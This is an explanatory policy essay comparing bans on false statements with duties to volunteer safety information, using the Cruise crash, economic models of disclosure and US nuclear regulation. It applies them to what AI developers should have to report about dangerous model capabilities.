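# Duties to Volunteer Safety Information and Bans on False Statements: Nuclear, Financial and Drug Regulation, and What AI Developers Should Have to Report

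## What is the difference between a ban on false statements and a duty to speak up?

Government agencies that oversee dangerous products get much of their information from the companies that make those products. Two kinds of legal rule govern what the companies tell them: a ban on false statements punishes a company for telling the agency something untrue, while a duty to volunteer requires it to give the agency certain information without being asked. The duty matters because a company can withhold a serious fact without saying anything untrue. Nuclear, financial and drug regulators have each had to decide when silence becomes an offence, and lawmakers now face the same decision for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both kinds of rule applied after a traffic accident in San Francisco in October 2023.

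On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to review its conduct. The firm found that more than 100 employees, including some of the briefers, had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. None of the briefers described the dragging aloud, even in three meetings where a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

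Each regulator was missing different information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, received a copy of the full video that same day. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the crash reports Cruise filed with the agency on 3 and 11 October left out the dragging, which the company first described in a report on 3 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that it heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but the Highway Patrol, which had also attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

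Cruise's representative phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. Kong (2023), the analyst who took the call, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that he told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. He did not mention the second movement or offer any video. The commission received the full video on 19 October, after a formal request.

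Both federal penalties were for Cruise's written reports. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the reports of 3 and 11 October. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it as long as the company keeps its promises. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepts responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof of intent to mislead, but that finding dealt mainly with the oral briefings. The record was false because of what it omitted. NHTSA's form required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so an account that ended when the car first stopped was inaccurate even if each sentence in it was true.

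California's penalties came closer to punishing silence. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit partly because it judged the cars unsafe and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement at the meeting, which the DMV classed as a misrepresentation. The California Public Utilities Commission objected to 15 days without a full account. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, but a commission judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed in June 2024 to pay that amount, $112,500 in total. The commission did not, however, rely on a general duty to volunteer information. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) cited a permit condition, under which Cruise had to send it every report that DMV rules required, and a procedural rule against misleading the commission.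 The commission interprets that rule to cover omitting essential facts, even unintentionally. None of the four authorities punished Cruise for silence alone; each could point to a conversation or report that the silence had made misleading.

### Five rules

The Cruise affair illustrates five rules that regulators use, each of which requires a company to say more than the one before.

A false statement is an assertion that is untrue when made, whether or not the speaker knows it. On 24 October Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared" information with its regulators, including the full video. Kong swore that this was inaccurate as far as the utilities commission was concerned, because Cruise provided the video only in response to a data request. Laws differ on whether an honest mistake counts as a violation, but most punish only false statements that are material, meaning they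 matter enough to affect the decision of the person relying on them. The dragging was clearly material, because the DMV had to decide whether these cars could behave safely after hitting someone, and the car's second movement was evidence that they could not.

*No half-truths.* A half-truth is a statement that is true as far as it goes but misleads by what it leaves out. The phone call to Kong is an example, because the car did stop but then started again. A pure omission, by contrast, is saying nothing at all about a subject. The distinction can decide a lawsuit. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an important securities-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

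Under a duty to answer fully when asked, the regulator's question sets the subject and the company must cover it. The commission's enforcement staff sent Cruise a request for information on 5 October. At a meeting on 18 October, Kong asked whether there was anything else relevant to the incident. By her account, the Cruise representative replied that a video was on its way and still did not say what was in it. The duty only helps if somebody knows enough to ask. Kong knew about the crash from the newspapers, but a fault that turns up inside a company, with no outside witnesses, may never prompt a question.

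A duty to *file scheduled reports* requires a company to disclose information at set times without being asked. NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report every 90 days on the miles its cars had driven in each zip code, software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge safety. The agency gets this information even if it suspects nothing. But under this schedule, a company can wait 89 days to report a fact that emerges the day after a report, and it can leave the fact out even then if it falls outside the listed topics.

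A duty to volunteer requires a company to give notice without being asked. It needs a trigger, the fact or finding that brings the duty into force, and a reporting clock, the time allowed between learning of the trigger and giving notice. Most such duties use listed triggers, which the rule names in advance. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report certain crashes within one calendar day and file an updated report on the tenth day. Under the order, new information can also trigger a report. A company that receives material new or materially different information about a crash it has already reported must file an update by the fifteenth of the following month. Some regulators add a residual duty, a general duty to report significant information that no listed trigger covers. The American nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.9, for example, gives a plant operator two working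 days to report information that it has identified as having significant implications for public safety.

The duty to report and the ban on false statements support each other. Cruise had to write to NHTSA on 3 October only because the crash was on the list of events that must be reported. Without that duty, prosecutors would have had no written report to call false.

### The same silence under each rule

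Suppose an AI developer files a safety report with a regulator in March, stating, "With the tools we have given it, the model cannot break into a defended company network without human help." The statement is true, and the developer has tested it properly. On 12 May, its engineers connect the same model to better software tools, and it breaks into a test network by itself. The developer tells nobody outside the company.

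| Rule | Does the silence break it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | No | The developer repeats the March claim as a description of the model's present abilities |
| No half-truths | Probably not | It makes a new statement about the model's safety and leaves the finding out |
| Answer fully when asked | No | The regulator asks a question that covers the finding |
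| File scheduled reports | Not yet | The next report falls due, perhaps the following March |
| Give notice unprompted | Only if a trigger covers the finding | The rule has a suitable listed trigger or a residual duty |

Whether the March statement was false depends on its wording. If the developer had written that the model "cannot" do this, with no mention of tools, and the model had been able to do it all along, the statement would have been false from the day of filing, although the developer did not know it. The developer would still not be guilty under a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods, even after the discovery in May, because what counts is what it knew when it wrote the statement.

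Half-truths leave more room for argument. A regulator could say that the developer is in effect still making its March claim in June if officials still rely on the safety report. That is a reasonable view of how safety reports work, but it stretches a rule about statements into a rule about keeping them up to date, and a company could fairly object that nobody had told it to update the report. A lawmaker who wants updates would do better to require them explicitly.

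Under the duty to volunteer, whether the developer must report this finding depends on which events trigger the duty. If the only triggers were deaths, injuries and stolen models, the developer could lawfully stay silent, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not been stolen. A trigger copied from NHTSA's update rule, with "safety report" in place of "crash", would cover the finding and require notice by 15 June. A residual duty would also cover it, if someone at the company judged it significant.

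### Concealment under federal law

The main American ban on lying to the federal government is *18 U.S. Code § 1001*. It applies to any matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch, and it normally carries up to five years in prison. It is an offence to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, use a document known to contain one, or conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The leading case against reading the concealment clause to cover a company that simply keeps quiet is *United States v. Safavian* (2008), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

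David Safavian was a senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 he asked its ethics lawyers whether he could accept a free seat on a chartered jet for a golf trip to Scotland. He wrote that his host, the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, had no business before the agency. He did not tell the lawyers, or an agency investigator the following year, that he had been passing Abramoff inside information about two properties the agency controlled. A jury convicted him of concealment, among other charges, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

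The appeals court reversed the concealment convictions. Both sides accepted that concealment is a crime only where the defendant had a legal duty to disclose, but they disagreed about where that duty could come from. Prosecutors first cited the general ethical standards for federal employees, which the judges found far too vague. Earlier concealment cases had relied on specific requirements to disclose specific information, and the court thought this necessary because the Constitution entitles people to fair warning of what is criminal. Prosecutors also argued that anyone who starts talking to the government must disclose all the relevant facts, but the court could find no authority for this. Lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing, and the judges refused to make people choose "between saying everything and saying nothing".

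The court sent the charges that Safavian had made false statements back for a new trial, and in discussing them it gave an example of an immaterial inaccuracy. Safavian had also written that Abramoff did all his work on Capitol Hill. If Abramoff had been dealing with an executive agency other than the GSA, that sentence would have been inaccurate but immaterial, because the ethics officer needed to know only about dealings with the GSA.

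The Justice Department had long given its prosecutors similar guidance. *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*, an archived page of its manual, explains that leaving required information off an application form can be concealment, but that the government must prove the defendant had a duty to disclose at the time. Section 1001 therefore adds criminal penalties to disclosure duties that other laws create, but creates none itself. The AI developer that says nothing in May commits no crime under the concealment clause unless another rule specifically required it to report.

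Where such a rule exists, a company can be prosecuted for staying silent. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Years before the Cruise crash, General Motors failed to do this for a faulty ignition switch to which it has attributed 15 deaths. In 2015 prosecutors charged it with concealment under section 1001, and the company admits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* that it failed to disclose the defect.

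Courts have not settled how far *Safavian* protects someone who is answering an agency's questions. Gregory Craig, a Washington lawyer, had replied to Justice Department officials who were trying to work out whether he had to register as an agent of Ukraine. The trial judge in *USA vs Gregory Craig* distinguished *Safavian* because the officials were asking in order to decide whether a legal obligation applied to Craig, and found that he had a duty to disclose. A jury then acquitted Craig, so no appeals court reviewed the point. Citing the two cases, Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) advises companies that come forward voluntarily to check whether their submissions omit anything they arguably had a legal duty to include.

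## Why is a ban on false statements not enough?

Bans on false statements and half-truths do not cover pure omissions. That would matter little if officials could infer from a company's silence what it was withholding. Officials who know that a company has tested its product and won't show them the results can guess that the results are bad. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981, and under their assumptions punishing lies is enough to make companies disclose everything.

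### The case that it is enough

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against lying. His example is a man selling apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. Suppose he labels a box "at least six apples". If it held seven, he could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, he does best to give the exact number.

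The same argument applies to safety. Suppose every company in an industry has tested its product and scored it from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), with all scores equally likely. Each company can publish its score or stay silent, and wants outsiders to rate its product as highly as possible. If no company published, outsiders would rate every product at the average, 0.5, so companies that scored above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The companies still silent would then be those between 0 and 0.5, and outsiders would rate them at 0.25. Companies above 0.25 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the rating for silence to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a company that scored 0 has no reason to publish, so outsiders can infer that a silent company scored 0. Economists call this unravelling.

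Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator. The decision-maker assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the interested party's best reply is to disclose everything.

Grossman concluded that people are better off without a disclosure law where the important facts cost nothing to disclose, partly because a broad law leads sellers to bury buyers in irrelevant detail. But he asked readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution", because it fails once disclosure has a cost. In a 1983 model by Verrecchia, which Jiang (2025) works through in *Communication games between managers and market*, a company publishes only if the better rating is worth more than the cost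 of publishing. The cost might be that rivals learn something useful. Call it c, measured on the same scale as the scores, and let T be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Silent companies then have an average score of T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst 20% of results hidden.

### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to hide

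A bigger problem than cost is that a safety regulator may not know what information a company has. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom said explicitly that his model needs a similar condition, that the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing that condition but did not pursue it.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) model managers who sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. When a company is silent, outsiders cannot tell whether it has bad news or no news. Companies with no news are average on the whole, so they raise the rating that outsiders give silent companies, and companies with bad news can hide among them.

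The safety scores show how much stays hidden. Let p be the probability that a company holds a result, and let x be the rating that outsiders give to a silent company. A company with a result above x publishes it, and one with a result below x keeps quiet. The silent group therefore contains companies with no result, which make up a share 1 − p of the industry and have an average score of ½, and companies hiding a result, which make up a share p·x and have an average score of x/2. The rating x must equal the average of the whole group:

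x = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is the threshold below which results stay hidden:

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a company holds a result (p) | Results that stay hidden | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
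|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Worst 49% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

Nobody in this model lies, and outsiders draw exactly the right conclusion from silence on average. But the results that stay hidden are always the worst ones, and at p = 0.9 a company with a score of 0.02 gets the same rating, 0.24, as a company that never ran a test.

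The AI developer in the earlier example, whose model broke into a test network in May, is closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. Outsiders could not know that its engineers had connected the model to better tools that month, so its silence in June looked the same as its silence in April. Drug companies have been in the same position. Marinovic and Varas (2016) report that GSK concealed two internal studies of a drug that outside researchers later linked to heart attacks. The government learned of the studies from four employees.

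### How well the model fits real behaviour

The assumption that scores are evenly spaced only simplifies the algebra. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that for any continuous distribution of results there is exactly one threshold, that it is always below the average, and that it rises as companies become more likely to have no information. The other assumptions matter more. A company in the model cares only about its rating today, can disclose at no cost and cannot fake a result, and outsiders know p and reason correctly about silence.

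People may be worse at that last task than the model assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), laboratory participants played a game in which a sender knew a fact and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts for a sender who expects to get away with it. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. If officials make the same mistake, silence is even more advantageous than the table suggests.

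Evidence from company managers points the other way. *How often do managers withhold information?*, by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, fitted a model of this type to voluntary annual earnings forecasts. It estimated that managers were unable to forecast, for reasons other than strategy, 35% of the time. Managers who could forecast withheld their information 17% of the time, and 24% of silent managers were withholding some. With p at 65%, the formula above predicts that 37% of results stay hidden, more than twice the estimated 17%. The comparison is rough, because the paper's model follows managers over several years and the hidden forecasts were inferred from the pattern of published ones.

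Smith suggests that managers might volunteer more bad news than a simple model predicts because they want a reputation for candour and fear lawsuits if they withhold it. The law partly creates the second motive, so it doesn't show what companies would do if the law only banned lying. Earnings are also unusually hard to hide, since the company has to publish the real figure within months. A dangerous ability that an AI company's engineers find in a model may never become public by itself.

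### Would a duty to speak stop companies from looking?

The main objection to a duty to volunteer information is that a company can avoid it by not looking for problems. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how much harm their products cause but can pay to find out, some more cheaply than others. A firm that gets a bad result can keep it to itself if disclosure is voluntary but not if it is mandatory, so mandatory disclosure makes the information worth less to the firm, and fewer firms look for it.

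In the safety-score example, a company that stays silent under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose must have no result, so outsiders rate it at 0.5. A company that tests must publish its score, which also averages 0.5, so testing doesn't change its expected rating. Under a mere ban on lying, with p at 0.5, a company that hasn't tested is rated 0.414. One that tests gets its true score if that is higher and 0.414 if it isn't, which averages 0.586. Because the company can hide bad results, testing raises its expected rating by 0.172. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing has some value even under a duty, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, but the value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure.

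They conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. This holds if firms are not liable for the harm they cause. It also holds under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care, because firms then take the required care and pay nothing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and ignore the risk, so in the basic model the two disclosure rules have the same effect, as long as firms can pay for all the harm.

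When voluntary disclosure does better than a duty to report, the extra tests it encourages help the public if they come out well, because people then buy a product they would have wrongly avoided. If the tests come out badly, nobody outside the firm hears about it, so an agency that mainly wants to know about dangers learns nothing from them. There is a better argument for the objection, which the model leaves out because its firms choose their level of care before they learn the risk. A company that finds a fault may quietly fix it, and if a duty to report discouraged companies from looking, some of those repairs would never happen.

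Polinsky and Shavell argue that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms look for risks, it should require them to disclose what they find, because a firm could no longer escape the duty by failing to test. Actual testing rules fall well short of this. American rules require makers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer. Regulators rarely know enough to specify every useful test, so firms could still avoid disclosure by skipping exploratory tests that no rule requires.

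Companies also learn about many dangers without looking for them. The engineers who gave the AI model better tools in May wanted a more useful product, and a duty to report what happened would hardly have stopped them. Such a duty would most deter optional experiments whose only purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous, which are the tests a regulator has most reason to require.

### When the audience is a regulator

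A buyer can respond to silence by paying a little less, but a regulator often has to choose between leaving a product on the market and withdrawing it, which makes silence safer for the company. Suppose the regulator would withdraw any product it believed to score below 0.2, and that p is 0.5. Every company with a result below 0.2 keeps quiet. The silent companies still have an average score of at least 0.41, whatever companies with better results do, so the regulator has no reason to withdraw their products and never receives the results that would have made it act. At p = 0.9 the average is at least 0.24 and the outcome is the same. Silence can give the regulator a reason to act only when p exceeds about 0.94.

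Regulators are better able to get information when a company needs their permission. An agency can refuse a permit to any applicant that doesn't hand over test results, which turns Grossman's argument about unlabeled products into a rule. This works because the company has to apply and the agency can require it to run the tests. After approval, every company is silent on most days, so the agency can't suspend a company just for being silent. Regulators therefore rely much more on a duty to volunteer information for new findings about a product already in use than for the original application.

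Grossman himself saw a use for a duty to disclose where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". A house can have so many possible defects that a seller would find it very expensive to vouch for every part, and much cheaper to mention the defects he knows about. An official in the buyer's position can ask little more than what Kong asked Cruise, which was whether there was anything else relevant.

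A regulator can also enforce a duty in ways that buyers can't. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm holds information, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Without some chance of detection, a company could ignore the duty and the table would apply as before.

The size and form of the penalty matter too. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models sellers who have a duty to disclose and buyers who can claim damages from a seller who hid something. If q is the chance of detection and the damages are β times what the buyer overpaid, the seller's choice between speaking and hiding stays the same as long as q·β is below 1. For example, if one concealment in ten is detected, damages have to exceed ten times the overpayment to make hiding unprofitable. Below that level,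 raising the damages can make sellers disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has kept quiet, which makes silence more profitable.

A fine paid to the state avoids that side effect, but it still has to exceed what a company gains by hiding bad results. Companies with the worst results gain the most by hiding them. If a flat fine, such as the $7,500 a day that Cruise paid in California, is too small, companies will disclose mildly bad results and hide the worst ones.

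## How did US nuclear regulation make silence a violation?

In 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ruled that a company could make a "false statement" by saying nothing. The ruling came from a dispute about the rock under a building site in Virginia. In 1987 the NRC replaced it with a written duty to volunteer information, which is clearer but covers less.

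### The fault at North Anna

Between 1968 and 1973 the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied for licences to build four reactors at North Anna, in Louisa County. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), a local geology professor warned in 1970 that serious faulting was evident at the site. A fault is a break along which the rock on either side has moved, and renewed movement could damage a reactor built on top of it. VEPCO's resident engineer did not understand the significance of the warning or pass it on to his superiors.

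On 30 April 1973 VEPCO issued its Final Safety Analysis Report, the main safety document in a licence application. The report stated that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected." The company had started its own study of the fault about a week earlier.

That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the government to reopen the licensing proceedings. Investigations confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, decided that the fault was inactive and posed no danger, and let construction continue.

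By then the agency had opened a separate inquiry into whether VEPCO had misled it. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a three-member panel, considered 19 alleged false statements. In 1975 it found that 12 were violations and fined VEPCO the maximum of $5,000 for each. The $60,000 total was 12 times the largest previous fine, but small next to the roughly $600 million VEPCO had already invested in the site. Both sides appealed within the agency, and in 1976 the Commission upheld seven violations and set the penalty at $32,500.

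Some of the charges concerned information VEPCO had left out. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memo from the Commission's secretary with a later rule attached, describes three omissions. VEPCO twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permits. It also failed to give reports by its own geology consultant to the Board or the agency's staff.

### How silence became a false statement

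The Atomic Energy Act allows the Commission to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application, and to impose fines. The sentence in the 1973 safety report clearly fits that phrase. The omissions fit less easily, because a company that withholds a consultant's report has not stated anything.

The Commission interpreted the phrase by its purpose. Commission staff needed full information to judge whether a site was safe, and an applicant could defeat their review by staying silent as well as by making a false statement. The Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) quotes the Commission's conclusion that the phrase "readily" covers silence on issues of major importance to licensing decisions.

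An omission was a violation only if the information was material, meaning that a reasonable member of the Commission's staff should consider it in doing their job. The Board had already ruled that materiality did not require proof that an official relied on the statement or would have acted differently. VEPCO could therefore violate the law by not disclosing a harmless fault, because officials had to know about the fault before they could study it and find out that it was harmless.

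VEPCO's main defence was that it had believed its statements. All the parties accepted that it had, but the Commission held that this made no difference. The Act mentions neither knowledge nor intent, and its purpose was to get accurate information to the agency. The Board conceded that a penalty cannot deter an innocent act, but argued that it can deter ignorance by making companies work harder to gather and check their information.

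The Board also treated VEPCO as knowing whatever its employees knew. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could escape responsibility whenever its staff or contractors failed to tell it something important. This partly answers the objection that a duty to report discourages companies from looking for problems, because a company gains nothing by keeping bad news from its managers. It may still gain by not running tests that could reveal problems.

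The Commission did, however, dismiss two charges about a consultant's mistaken opinion, because he had held it sincerely and investigated properly. In 1975, Board member Lester Kornblith would have found only six false statements, because the agency's reporting requirements had changed several times between 1968 and 1973 and VEPCO might not always have known what they were.

The federal appeals court upheld the Commission's order in full in 1978. A footnote in its opinion mentions a May 1977 Justice Department memo that recommended against prosecuting VEPCO under section 1001, the criminal law on false statements and concealment. The court declined to consider the memo, calling it irrelevant. VEPCO could face a civil fine without having committed a crime, because section 1001 requires knowing and willful conduct and nobody claimed that VEPCO had meant to deceive.

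### Why the Commission split the rule in 1987

For the next decade the NRC used the term "material false statement" for deliberate lies, honest mistakes and omissions. It applied the term to one company that had not mentioned, in a conversation with officials, that it had received some draft reports. Most people understood the term as an accusation of lying. A committee reviewing the agency's enforcement heard 46 witnesses, and many discussed this policy. The Commission came to believe that companies might withhold information for fear of the label.

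The NRC therefore wrote two separate duties into a new regulation, 10 CFR 50.9 (*Completeness and accuracy of information*, 1987), with matching provisions for other holders of nuclear licences.

Paragraph (a) requires the information a company gives the NRC, and the records the NRC makes it keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. A company can violate this paragraph by an honest mistake, and the word "complete" means that it also covers half-truths.

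Paragraph (b) covers pure omissions. A company must notify the NRC's regional office within two working days of identifying information that has a significant implication for public health and safety or for national defence and security. It violates the paragraph only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant. The duty does not apply where another rule already requires the company to report the information.

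Paragraph (b) substantially narrowed the 1976 ruling, although the Commission said that it created no new obligation and merely codified the ruling "in a modified form". Under the 1976 ruling, a company had to pass on any information material to a licensing decision, however unexpected its source. Under paragraph (b), it has to do so only after recognising the information's significance.

The resident engineer at North Anna received the professor's warning in 1970 and did not understand its importance. VEPCO could be liable for his silence under the 1976 ruling, but probably not under paragraph (b), unless the NRC could show that somebody at the company had recognised what the warning meant. VEPCO would still have violated paragraph (a) in 1973, when it wrote that it neither knew of nor suspected any faulting. But between 1970 and 1973 the agency would have had no claim under section 50.9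 unless the company had submitted something else about the geology that was incomplete.

### Objections to the new duty

The NRC received comments from 23 organisations and individuals, and many of them opposed paragraph (b) altogether. Several called it vague because it did not define "significant", and predicted that cautious companies would flood the agency with information. According to Chilk, the NRC replied that a company would have to report only information it had itself recognised as significant, and would not have to guess what officials might consider material. The NRC added that it had published examples of how a company could tell what was significant.

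This reply deals with vagueness and flooding, but it rewards slow evaluation. The two-day clock starts when the company identifies the information as significant, so a company that studies a worrying result for six months still has two working days to report it afterwards. The NRC said it would look for objective signs that a company had recognised a finding's significance. Such signs can expose a company that pretends not to have understood, but they don't help when a company really hasn't. Some other regulators avoid this problem by asking what the company should have known.

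Another commenter argued that the Atomic Energy Act only let the Commission punish false statements in applications and in answers to its formal questions. The Commission relied instead on its general powers to license plants and make rules. The Act lets it revoke a licence if the holder breaks any of its regulations, so once it had a regulation requiring disclosure, it no longer needed to treat silence as a false statement.

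Some commenters wanted the NRC to keep using the harsh label widely so that companies would take more care. The Commission thought it would get better information by reserving the label for egregious cases, which included deliberate falsehoods and "careless disregard". One commissioner, Kenneth Carr, described careless disregard as a reckless or callous indifference to one's responsibilities. Ordinary mistakes could still lead to fines under the new regulation.

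The NRC's proposed rule would have required licensed reactor operators, the people in the control room, to personally notify the agency of significant information. After considering the comments, the Commission dropped this duty from the final rule and kept only the accuracy requirement for operators. The duty to volunteer information falls on the company, so an operator who reports a danger to a manager has no separate duty under this rule to tell the NRC if the manager does nothing.

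The enforcement policy issued with the rule graded violations by severity, with Level I the most serious. Wilful failures to report, and failures involving very significant information, were Level I or II. It was a Level II violation for an official to withhold, through careless disregard, information that the company had identified as significant. Less culpable failures to report such information were Level III.

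The same policy gave companies a reason to correct their errors, because the NRC would generally take no action if they did so before it relied on the information or asked about it. The policy was also more lenient toward spoken errors, because speakers have less time than writers to check facts. The NRC would normally act on an unintentional, unsworn oral error only if it involved significant information from a company official, or if the company failed to correct the error after receiving a written record of it from the NRC.

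### The listed duties

Nuclear operators report most problems under rules that name the events in advance. The NRC adopted the main one, 10 CFR 50.72, in February 1980, less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. It originally required operators to report 12 kinds of significant event within an hour. The agency later separated emergencies from other events and gave operators longer to report some non-emergency events. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* sets out the current deadlines for non-emergency events.

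| Rule | What triggers a report | Reporting clock |
|---|---|---|
| 50.72 | A departure from the plant's technical specifications in the circumstances the rules allow | 1 hour |
| 50.72 | A shutdown that those specifications require, an emergency cooling discharge, or a news release | 4 hours |
| 50.72 | A degraded or unanalysed condition, or a condition that could have disabled a safety function | 8 hours |
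| 50.73 | Listed plant events, in a written report | 60 days |
| Part 21 | A defect or a breach of requirements that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days after a responsible officer learns of it, with a written report to follow |
| 50.9(b) | Other information the company has identified as significant | 2 working days |

Most of these triggers leave a company little room for interpretation. Its staff know, for example, whether the reactor has shut down. An "unanalysed condition" takes more judgment to identify. It is a state that the plant's safety analysis did not consider and that significantly reduces safety, so this trigger can catch problems that nobody thought to list.

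A company can break Part 21 without ever recognising a danger, whereas paragraph (b) applies only once the company has recognised it. The 1987 enforcement policy made it a Level III violation to review a possible defect so poorly that the company missed something it should have reported.

Paragraph (b) excludes anything that other rules cover, so it applies to less as the lists of required reports grow. Between its VEPCO decision and 1987, the NRC added Part 21 and the two event-reporting rules. The NRC appears to rarely enforce paragraph (b) on its own. To prove a violation, it must show what the company had recognised. A company that recognised a danger and hid it will often have filed something inaccurate as well, and that violation of paragraph (a) is easier to prove.

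### What happened at Davis-Besse

The best-known modern case of a nuclear operator misinforming the NRC involved FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. That August the NRC sent a bulletin asking operators of similar reactors about their own nozzles and inspections. FirstEnergy replied with incomplete and inaccurate descriptions of its past inspections. In particular, it did not make clear how much boric acid deposits had obscured workers' view of the lid.

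NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but after further discussions with the company, the agency let it run until February 2002. In March, during the shutdown, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was left to hold in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

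In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine for both safety violations and the inaccurate information. The following year FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and accepted that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the agency. Juries later convicted two former employees.

Paragraph (a) of section 50.9 was the relevant part because FirstEnergy had answered a question wrongly. Paragraph (b) would have been a weak basis for a case about the months before workers found the hole, because the NRC would have had to show that the company had already identified the corrosion as a significant danger. Paragraph (a) worked only because the NRC had learned from the cracks at Oconee what to ask about. Once workers found the hole, it was a degraded condition, which operators already had to report under 50.72.

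### Suppliers outside the rule

Section 50.9 applies to companies that hold a licence or have applied for one, but other firms also seek NRC approval. A reactor designer, for example, may submit a topical report, a technical document on one safety subject that many plants can use once the NRC has approved it. An error in such a report can therefore affect many reactors.

In 2013 James Lieberman, a former director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement, petitioned the agency to extend the rules to these firms. The NRC agreed that the issue had merit. It wrote in the Federal Register (2015) that anyone seeking its approval should have to submit complete and accurate information, and that it was important for firms holding an approval to report significant safety information, as licensees do.

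The NRC gave an example involving casks for transporting and storing radioactive material. More than once, it had approved an unlicensed firm's description of its quality assurance programme, and inspectors later found that the firm was not doing some of the work adequately. The NRC could not take enforcement action against such a firm for submitting incomplete or inaccurate information, and could only issue an administrative notice.

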